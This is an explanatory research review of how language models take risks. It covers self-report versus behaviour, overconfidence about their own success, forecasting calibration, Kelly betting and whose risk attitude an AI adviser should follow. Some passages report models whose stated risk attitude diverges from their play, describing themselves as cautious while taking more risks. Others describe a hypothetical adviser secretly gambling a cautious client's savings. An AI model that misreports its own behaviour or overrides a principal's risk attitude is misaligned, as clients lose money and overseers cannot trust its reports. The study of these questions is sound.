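An operator might hope to avoid this testing by asking a model how much risk it takes. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's answer and its behaviour depend on the same internal representation. The researchers added vectors to the internal activations of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the technique that Tak and colleagues used to induce emotions. They measured the effect on two questionnaires and two risk-taking games, one about turning over cards and one about pumping up a balloon that may burst. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations beyond the average effect of random vectors.

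Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed a model's questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not change its play in any of 40 tests. Vectors built from a model's own choices in a game changed its play in all 16 tests but had little effect on its questionnaire answers. A vector built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other game.

Vectors built from direct instructions, such as an order to turn over as many cards as possible, seemed to change both answers and play. But about two thirds of their effect on play disappeared when the researchers removed the parts of the vectors linked to superficial features of the prompts, mainly cues about large quantities.

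The team then combined a vector that affects play with one that affects answers, setting one to increase risk-taking and the other to reduce it. In 69% to 89% of these attempts, depending on the model, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions. For example, a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks in play.

An outside intervention of this kind shows that a model's statements and behaviour can differ, but not whether they do in ordinary use. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) studied 11 frontier models on four kinds of behaviour, including risk-taking, and found that self-reports agreed with behaviour only in some cases. Kocielnik and colleagues describe earlier evidence that even specific statements of intent match behaviour only within the same session, where the model may simply be acting in line with the answer it has just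 given.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' questionnaire answers with people's ratings of how the models behaved. The average correlation was 0.09, though the traits were matters of style, such as verbosity, and did not include attitude to risk. People's self-reports also correlate weakly with their own behavior. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites correlations of roughly 0 to 0.20, including for risk preference.

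*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences estimated in dedicated choice tasks did not consistently explain how models played strategic games, where the models favoured their own payoff more than the tasks had suggested. Choices in one game predicted choices in another better than the estimated preferences did. A trial for a model that will manage a pension fund should therefore resemble the real job, with sums of the same size and the same kind of beneficiary.

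## Are more capable models more confidently wrong when they act on their beliefs?

More capable models are usually less overconfident than weaker ones on the same tasks, but mainly because they succeed more often while stating about the same confidence. On hard tasks, even leading models greatly overestimate how often they will succeed. Their ability to tell which tasks they are likely to succeed at has improved much less consistently.

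Most of the gambles in earlier sections came with the odds or a record of past results, but an agent deciding whether to take on a job has to estimate its own chance of success.

### A contract that pays or costs a dollar

Suppose a model receives offers of work that pay $1 if it succeeds and cost $1 if it fails. With a probability p of success, the expected gain from accepting is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1 dollars

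A risk-neutral model should therefore accept whenever p is above 50%. A model that believes it has a 75% chance of success expects to gain $0.50 per contract, so it takes every one. If its true success rate is 45%, it loses $0.10 per contract on average, even though accepting maximises expected value by its own estimates. It would do better to toss a coin over each offer, which would halve the average loss to $0.05 per offer, or to decline every offer and lose nothing.

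The model's accuracy, or how often it succeeds, is 45%. Its calibration is poor because its stated probability of success, 75%, is 30 percentage points too high. Discrimination is its ability to give higher probabilities to tasks it will solve than to tasks it will fail.

A model can have perfect discrimination and still lose money. If its stated confidence were 93% on every task it would solve and 60% on every task it would fail, the average would still be about 75%, and the model would still take every contract. If it lowered each figure by 30 points, it would accept only the tasks it could solve and gain $0.45 per offer. A model with a stated confidence of 45% on every task would be well calibrated but unable to tell the tasks apart, so it would decline them all.

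Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Because the Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, a change in the score doesn't show which of the two changed.

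### Do models know which tasks they can do?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models on contracts with exactly these payoffs. They began with a simpler experiment on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model read a task and, without solving it, estimated the probability that it would succeed in one attempt. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that failing after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. Each model attempted the tasks separately.

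The team tested Llama, GPT and Claude models and ordered each family by its scores on four capability benchmarks. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though nearly all ranked tasks by their likelihood of success better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with capability, and discrimination (how well a model separates tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail) tended to improve. That improvement started from a low level, and most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either overconfidence or discrimination.

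These results are for models answering without extended reasoning. The team switched it off because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task in its reasoning before stating its confidence, and the stated confidence would then not have been a prediction.

### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment, each model received nine contract offers one after another, with $1 for success and a $1 penalty for failure. For each one, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. All earlier offers, its code and the results stayed in the conversation, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as signs of overconfidence.

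For most of the models, the team drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. The 512 runs covered every possible sequence of nine tasks, each either solvable or unsolvable. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore break even on average, while perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per contract offered. Choosing among these contracts should be easier than choosing real work, because the team left out tasks that some models had solved and others had failed.

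GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures. It kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had started to require a higher stated probability of success before accepting, but it had not become better at recognising hard tasks, since its AUROC did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. After eight rounds of feedback, every model still predicted a success rate above the true 50%.

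The models' decisions nevertheless followed from their estimates. At each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold such that the model accepted contracts above it and declined those below. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. A rational chooser is indifferent at its threshold t, so its utility at profit w must satisfy

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

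If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a threshold of 50% gives u(−1) = −1, which is risk-neutral. A threshold of 80% gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar is four times as bad as gaining one is good. The fitted utilities rose with profit in every model, as a rational chooser's would, and every model was risk-averse. The team concludes that the models lost potential profit mainly because their estimates were too high, and that their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates.

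It is less certain that the models are risk-averse than that they are rational. The prompt told them to decline any contract on which they were not confident, which encourages a threshold above 50%. A model that treated its own stated 80% as unreliable would also behave this way without being risk-averse.

Whatever its source, this caution protected the models from their overconfidence. A model that believes it has a 75% chance of success but requires 80% will decline the contract that loses $0.10. If training makes the same model risk-neutral without correcting its beliefs, it will accept the contract. The move towards expected value described in earlier sections could therefore worsen decisions that depend on a model judging its own abilities. The contract experiment doesn't show whether this has happened, since it included no models from 2026.

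### Confidence during long tasks

A model might judge its chances better once it has started a task. To test this, Barkan and colleagues had ten OpenAI and Claude models try to fix 499 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source programs. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one. Four of the ten were reasoning models with reasoning switched on.

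All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination (how well their confidence separated successes from failures), but it later rose gradually on tasks they failed too. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after finishing than at the start. To the researchers' surprise, the reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse, on both overconfidence and discrimination.

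*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps on 100 harder software tasks. A second copy of each model reviewed the finished work, without being able to run it, and estimated the probability that it was correct. The last two columns below apply the dollar contract to those averages.

| Model | Estimated success | Actual success | Expected gain by its own estimate | Actual average if it took every contract |
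|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | +$0.46 | −$0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | +$0.54 | −$0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | +$0.22 | −$0.46 |

Reviewing the finished work did not help the models tell good attempts from bad. AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 after the review, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 when the models had seen only the task and the existing code. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Gemini's average estimate before any work began was 99%, so its estimates could vary little between easier and harder tasks.

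Asking the reviewer to search for bugs lowered its confidence, but the benefit differed between models. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on correct and incorrect work, so its calibration improved but its discrimination did not. A standard statistical correction to GPT's original estimates cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the search for bugs cut it only to 0.30. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failed work and 8 points on successful work, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though this could again be chance. An operator with records of past jobs can therefore correct average overconfidence fairly easily, but can't use that correction to identify which jobs will fail.

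The two studies found different changes in confidence during a task. In one, a separate copy of Opus 4.5 watched the work, and its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the true rate of 27%. The drop was nearly useless for predicting failure, because it was about as large on successful attempts as on failed ones. In the other study, the Sonnet models that grew more confident were judging their own work while doing it.

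That difference in roles may matter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence without retraining. However, Kaddour and colleagues found that models did not consistently favour their own software. GPT was 23 points more confident in its own work than in another model's, while Gemini favoured GPT's work over its own by 19 points.

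### Why success rates matter more than modesty

Larger models seem to become better calibrated largely because they get more answers right, rather than because they get better at expressing doubt. A model that always says it is 85% sure is badly overconfident if it gets 40% of answers right, but perfectly calibrated on average if it gets 85% right. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compared open models of different sizes on multiple-choice questions and found a median stated confidence between 80% and 100% in every model and task. Within each family, larger models were more accurate and had lower calibration error.

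A more recent comparison looks similar. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 is a leading open model. Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B have about 9 billion parameters each, and Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work. The predictions below are the actual success rates plus the reported overconfidence.

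| Model | Easier tasks: predicted | Easier tasks: actual | Harder tasks: predicted | Harder tasks: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

GLM-5.2 predicted the highest success rates but was the least overconfident, overestimating its success by 13 to 15 points, compared with 22 to 41 for the small models. Its predictions were closer to its actual results because it completed more tasks. All three models lowered their predictions for harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

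People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports it in 11 models, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across several kinds of question. The paper's cleanest test is LifeEval, in which a model guesses the age at which a person will die from their sex and current age, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability. The models were overconfident for the one-year range, averaging 34% confidence when the true probability was under 10%, but underconfident for the 20-year range, averaging 81% when the true probability was 92%.

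Because of the hard–easy effect, a more capable model's calibration is only partly reassuring. Switching to a better model should usually reduce overconfidence on the same work, but much of that overconfidence may return if the operator uses the model for harder work.

Larger models aren't always better calibrated, even on a fixed set of questions. On LifeEval, Llama 3.1 70B made slightly better guesses than the 8B version, but its average confidence was 72%, compared with 60% for the 8B, and its calibration error was 0.185, compared with 0.142. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared models of different sizes on questions about medical images. The larger models tended to be more accurate, but their calibration was better in only eight of fifteen comparisons and worse in seven.

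Post-training can also worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were less well calibrated than the same models before that tuning. The stage of training that makes a model more useful could therefore also make its stated confidence less trustworthy.

### What reasoning training adds

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of reasoning models. It compares six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, to conversational models from the same families. Each model worked through a question, considered how sure it was, and chose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models did better on all three of calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

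Greater accuracy does not explain the reasoning models' advantage. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right 57% of the time and the conversational version 64%. Yet the reasoning version's confidence matched its accuracy more closely (calibration error of 0.209 against 0.246) and better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC of 0.721 against 0.643).

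In the published results, Qwen3 with thinking switched on has exactly the same figures as a different model, QwQ, on every dataset, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out Qwen3 removes six comparisons, and reasoning models still win 27 of the remaining 30.

To examine how the advantage arises, Yoon and colleagues also stopped the models at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they worked, but the conversational models' did not. Removing passages in which a model explored alternatives or changed course made calibration worse. Conversational models improved when the prompt showed them examples of this kind of reasoning, so at least part of the benefit comes from the reasoning itself.

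Michael and colleagues found the same pattern on LifeEval. Five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six conversational models, although the two groups' guesses were almost equally good. Stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 in the reasoning group and 0.48 in the conversational group. The conversational group included some older and smaller models, but more closely matched pairs also differed. For example, DeepSeek-R1's error was 0.031 and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.124.

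Considering alternatives may help when a model can check an answer against what it knows, as with a trivia question or a life table. This could explain why reasoning models did no better on the software repairs, where success depends on tests the model has not seen and on interactions with the rest of the program. The explanation is only plausible, because the studies also use different models.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes work by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets sharply lowered models' accuracy while their confidence stayed high. Gema and colleagues similarly found that long reasoning can lead models away from easy answers.

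### Knowing when to decline

A model can act on low confidence by declining to answer. Most benchmarks give no credit for this, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that declines. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that this scoring reinforces overconfidence during post-training. Their benchmark of factual questions subtracts wrong answers from right ones and scores refusals as zero. These payoffs match the dollar contract, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

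Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition. It answered 79% of the questions correctly at its highest effort setting, so it must have been wrong on about 12% and have declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Under the contract, it would earn $0.67 per question, compared with $0.79 if it had declined every question it got wrong.

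The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2 this is about 12 out of 21, or 57%, while the lowest rate is 4%, for two Gemini 4 models. Despite this high rate, some of Fable 5.2's errors may have been reasonable risks, because about 87% of its complete answers were right, far above the 50% at which answering becomes worthwhile.

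A model that answers few questions correctly can also have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer nearly all the others. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. A model with that rate that answered 10% of questions correctly would get about 7% wrong, for a net score of about 3. It would rarely mislead anyone, but it would not be much use because it would leave most questions unanswered.

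On the previous edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of questions correctly and had a net score of 43, which implies that it answered 24% wrong and declined or partly answered 9%. Fable 5.2 halved the share of wrong answers without declining a larger share of questions, on a newer edition from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from broader knowledge. But Fable 5.2 also declined or partly answered a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly, about 43% compared with 27% for Fable 5.1.

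### Forecasts by single models

Forecasting questions test beliefs that a model can't simply recall. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. Accuracy was between 64% and 69%, but calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Nel concludes that extra reasoning harms calibration.

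A misreading of the prompt probably explains much of that gap. Models had to answer yes or no and then give the probability that the answer was yes. Judging from its scores, GPT-5.2 answered no about 230 times, yet it gave a probability below 50% only once. It seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer instead. If so, its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 65%, which still makes it about 15 points overconfident. By the same comparison, Opus 4.5, which mostly followed the instruction, was overconfident by 4 or 5 points, and Qwen3 by 16. The study therefore can't support the conclusion about reasoning.

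Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used 3,000 questions from another market, Polymarket, and gave models only the question. On events from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216. Qwen2.5 improved from 0.234 at 7 billion parameters to 0.210 at 32 billion, but newer and more expensive Claude models did no better than the others. Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

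This lack of progress is more striking because the newer models had an advantage. Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026, so it could have included the outcomes of some events that the study counts as unknown. But models that can't look anything up may soon reach a limit that has little to do with their judgement.

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), most models were overconfident, especially about events they thought likely. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better calibrated when asked directly for a probability, and its Brier score of 0.135 beat the human crowd's 0.149. When asked to make predictions in the form of a story, o3 was no better calibrated than other models.

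*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) shows how a single score can hide differences in calibration. The models it tested all had Brier scores between 0.18 and 0.22, but calibration error was typically 0.05 or less for strong models and between 0.06 and 0.20 for weaker ones. The ranking of models also changed with the measure. Strong models can evidently be well calibrated about events in the world, even though models from around the same time were badly overconfident about their own software.

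### Forecasting systems against the best people

The best results come from systems that search for news, divide a question into parts and combine several models' estimates, so they don't measure how well a single model judges odds on its own.

Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. In 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better). Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI.

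The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems' predictions on later questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that no humans were competing in the current comparison.

A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. Chance could easily produce the summer gap, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so the summer result describes the best bots, and a typical bot is much weaker.

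A model can also match skilled forecasters without knowing anything the market does not. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the current market price for some questions. Dominus (2026) analysed 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, and found that none clearly beat the price they had been shown, while 442 scored worse than it. A forecaster that repeats the price will be as accurate as the market but have no reason to trade. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs $0.60, a model that also puts the event's probability at 60% expects to gain nothing from buying it. A model that puts the probability at 75% expects to gain $0.15 and buys, but if the market was right, it bought only because its estimate was too high.

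## Is maximising expected value right when the money belongs to someone else?

Maximising expected value is a good policy for a model that places many small, independent bets for someone who can easily cover the losses. It is a bad policy for most people's life savings, because extra money matters less the more people have, and because a large loss can leave them unable to recover. Between these cases, the right amount of risk depends on the principal, the person or organisation the model decides for. Philosophers disagree about whether a decision-maker must always follow the principal's attitude to risk. Current models can change their advice drastically because of one unreliable answer about that attitude.

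### Many small bets

Many people would refuse a coin flip that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán suggest in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) that the same people would be more willing to accept a hundred such flips. One flip gains $125 on average (the paper gives $250, apparently without halving the difference between the win and the loss). A hundred flips gain $12,500 on average, and the chance of an overall loss falls from 50% to about 7%.

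This works only if the person can afford an unlucky run, which could cost up to $75,000, and the flips are independent. A hundred loans to businesses in one town are not independent, because one large factory closing could cause many of them to default.

A principal also has little reason for caution when a bet is small compared with their wealth. As the earlier dollar gambles illustrated, someone with logarithmic utility is almost risk-neutral about such a bet but cautious about a large one. A model that makes thousands of small purchases for a company should therefore be close to risk-neutral, while one that manages a person's retirement fund should usually be more cautious.

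### Staking everything on a good bet

Suppose a model can bet any share of a fund, at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning. Every dollar it stakes gains 20 cents on average, so a model that maximises expected value stakes everything, every time. After ten rounds, the expected size of the fund is

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times the starting amount

But a single loss empties the fund. The chance of winning all ten rounds, which would multiply the fund by 1,024, is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. In the other 99.4% of cases, the principal has nothing. The hundred coin flips each put a fixed sum at risk, so wins and losses added up and tended to average out, whereas here each bet is a share of what remains, so the results multiply.

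A more careful model could stake a fixed share f of the fund each round. A win multiplies the fund by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds, about 60% of bets win, so the logarithm of the fund grows per round by about

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is largest where its slope is zero:

0.6 / (1 + f) = 0.4 / (1 − f), which gives f = 0.2

The share that maximises long-run growth is called the Kelly stake, after the researcher John Kelly. Here it is 20%, and g(0.2) is about 0.020, so the fund typically grows by about 2% per round. Staking more than about 39% makes the fund shrink in the long run, even though every bet is favourable. At 40%, the expected fund after 100 rounds is about 2,200 times the starting amount, but the median fund is 22% smaller than at the start.

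Over enough rounds, Kelly betting will almost certainly beat betting any other fixed share, but that does not make it the only correct policy. Maximising the growth rate g is the same as maximising expected logarithmic utility, which is only one possible attitude to risk, and other utility functions lead to other stakes.

| Utility of wealth w | Share staked | Growth of expected fund, per round | Typical long-run growth, per round |
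|---|---|---|---|
| w (risk-neutral) | 100% | 20% | none: the fund is lost |
| √w | 38% | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| ln w (Kelly) | 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| −1/w | 10% | 2% | 1.5% |

A principal who needs the money after ten rounds may not care much about long-run growth. The Kelly stake has a 5.5% chance of losing more than half the fund by then, compared with 0.2% for the 10% stake. It is not a mistake to accept slower growth to reduce that risk.

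Overconfidence is a reason to stake less, whatever the principal's attitude to risk. If the model estimates a 60% chance of winning but the true figure is 55%, staking 20% of the fund produces no long-run growth. If the true figure is 50%, the fund shrinks by about 2% per round. Most of the gaps between predicted and actual success in the previous section were larger than ten points.

### Whose attitude to risk should the model use?

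Suppose a patient must either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18 years. The gamble loses only 1.8 years on average, but a reasonable person might still accept the certain loss to avoid the risk of losing 18. The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses this example in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) to ask how a doctor or relative should choose for the patient. They might be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own, or they might have to use the same attitude as everyone else who chooses for others, or they might have to defer to the patient's attitude.

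It makes some sense to let human professionals use their own attitude to risk. A doctor, for example, need not order every test that an anxious patient wants. It makes less sense to let a language model do so, because its attitude is a by-product of training and may change with the order in which the options are listed. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, argue that developers' attitudes to risk deserve some weight because developers share responsibility for what their systems do. But a developer who fears lawsuits may want more caution than is good for the client.

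Deferring to the client's attitude to risk is more attractive when that attitude is known, but it has limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a client may be averse to risk in every individual investment and also averse to the risk of a poor retirement. Avoiding risk in each investment makes a poor retirement more likely. They reproduce hypothetical results from the broker Charles Schwab for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio grew to about $390,000 and an aggressive one to about $892,000, but their worst losses along the way were 14% and 44% respectively. Some clients have attitudes that few advisers would want to serve, such as a wish to put all their savings into lottery tickets.

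How closely an AI agent should follow its user's attitude to risk may depend on why that attitude matters. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an adviser who secretly makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If caution is only a means of getting money, the client has lost nothing, and an AI agent can be more like an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude to risk experts choose and whose track record users can inspect. If the client also values not having such risks taken with their money, the adviser has harmed them despite the profit, and an AI agent should act as a proxy that copies its user's attitude.

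### What if the client's attitude is unknown?

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when choosing for someone else, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the seatbelts in the back are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to repair the seatbelts and arrive late, even if all of them would have preferred to take the risk.

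Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this default treats a loss as worse than a missed gain of the same size, which is already a strongly risk-averse assumption. A client whose adviser is too cautious also loses something, the chance of a larger pension. The seatbelt case may also be persuasive because the possible loss is death and caution causes only a short delay, whereas investment choices are rarely so one-sided. Buchak (2026) has since argued that taking risks for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across several people, which could give the default a firmer basis.

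Other philosophers reject Buchak's rule for different reasons. Luc Bovens, whom Thoma discusses, thinks it reasonable to choose more cautiously for people than they would for themselves, even when their own choice would be rational and well informed. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for someone even though it does not maximise expected utility. This is easiest to justify when all the options are bad. For example, a business with $50,000 that must repay $100,000 tomorrow might prefer a 45% chance of doubling its money to certain bankruptcy, although the bet loses $5,000 on average.

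Pavel Atanasov's review of 18 studies, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people chose slightly more cautiously for others than for themselves, though that does not settle how they should choose. The difference appeared when losses were possible but not when the choices involved only gains. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 also became more cautious when a person would receive the tokens, but their gamble involved only gains, which weakens the defence that they were choosing as people do.

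Legal duties are another reason not to pursue expected value alone. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), by Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, explains that regulators require investment advice to be suitable, which in practice means it must follow from the client's goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that developers have a duty of care. A developer who knows that an agent takes dangerous risks and sells it without adequate precautions is reckless, and one who never tested for such risks is negligent. They expect the law on AI agents to remain unsettled for some time. They suggest modelling disclosure on the American rules for workplace pensions, which require plan operators to show each fund's returns over one, five and ten years beside a market benchmark.

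### One client or a thousand?

A developer's model might manage $10,000 for each of 1,000 clients and stake all of it once on the 60% bet. If the bets are independent, about 600 clients double their money and about 400 lose everything. The developer sees the total rise by about 20%, from $10 million to $12 million, with very little uncertainty, even though each client has a 40% chance of losing the full $10,000.

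The moral proxy problem, as Thoma describes it in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, is whether an artificial agent should stand in for its user or for a designer or regulator who controls many such agents. If it stands in for its user, it should be able to share the user's aversion to risk. If it stands in for the designer or regulator, it should be risk-neutral, because that almost certainly produces better total results across all the agents.

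The total is a poor guide when the gains and losses go to different people, since the 600 winners do not compensate the 400 losers. The argument also holds only if the bets are largely independent. If all 1,000 depend on the same market, there is a 40% chance that every client is ruined at once. Copies of one model are especially likely to make the same bet for the same reason.

Thoma also gives two arguments for the user's viewpoint. First, it seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that they did not control and that make sense only from the designer's position. Second, where reasonable people disagree about risk, a company arguably should not impose one view on all of them.

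Deferring to each user creates its own problem, as a variation on the 20-token gamble shows. Suppose a model must either give two clients 9 tokens each or flip a coin to decide which of them gets 20. Each client has the utility function x^0.8, so each values the gamble at 8.41 tokens and prefers the sure 9. Yet the option they both prefer pays out 18 tokens in total, while the coin flip always pays out 20. Someone who cares about equality may still favour 9 each. But according to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, similar conflicts between deference and better outcomes arise even where the standard objections to deference do not apply.

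### One answer can move a third of the portfolio

A model that defers to its client must first find out what the client wants. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether two small open models could infer risk preferences from a description of a person. Llama 3 8B classed 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk-averse. The researchers count this as a success because earlier studies found women more risk-averse on average. Applying that average to an individual client is closer to stereotyping, and a woman who is happy to take risks would probably get the wrong portfolio. On a harder task, in which the models chose between gambles and sure amounts, their answers hardly varied with the described person's sex or age.

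Asking the client seems better, although people answer questions about risk inconsistently. An American survey asked 3,712 people the same four-level question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009, and 41% changed their answer. Bakshi and colleagues used these answers in October 2026 to audit seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They wrote two profiles for each of 800 real households, identical except that one gave the 2007 answer about risk and the other the 2009 answer. They then asked each model what share of the household's financial assets should be in stocks.

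When the answer differed, the recommended share of stocks changed by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Asking the same question twice changed it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation in the models' replies cannot explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5's recommendations changed least, by 24 points, compared with 27 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

Some movement is appropriate, because an answer contains information about the client. The 2008 financial crisis also fell between the two surveys and must have changed some people's real attitudes. The team therefore repeated the test with people who had answered a different risk question twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The average movement was about as large as in the first test.

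To estimate how much movement is justified, Bakshi and colleagues treated each answer as a mixture of true attitude and noise. If ρ is the correlation between the two answers and R² is the share of variation in answers that facts such as age and wealth predict, a change in the answer should move the estimated attitude by a fraction

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

When a client's answer moves up one level on the scale, their true attitude has therefore probably changed by only about a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. The estimate assumes that a model told that the answer is very reliable responds to it as it would to the client's true attitude. It also depends on the answers' actual reliability, ρ. If ρ were 0.8, the excess would be 30% to 50% for six of the models and close to zero for Claude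 Sonnet 5.5.

### Asking once more

The simplest remedy was to tell the models that about four in ten people change their answer within two years. This made most of them steadier, but it also moved their recommendations towards a generic middle portfolio. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%, which overrode their caution if it was real.

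Bakshi and colleagues then tested a clarifying question on 200 of the households. They gave each model the client's previous answer and a new one that was one level away. When asked, the client said in one version that the new answer was a mistake and in another that the change was deliberate. Good advice should change if the new answer was deliberate but not if it was a mistake.

| Method | Movement after a mistaken answer | Response to a real change, compared with no remedy |
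|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Warning that answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| One clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

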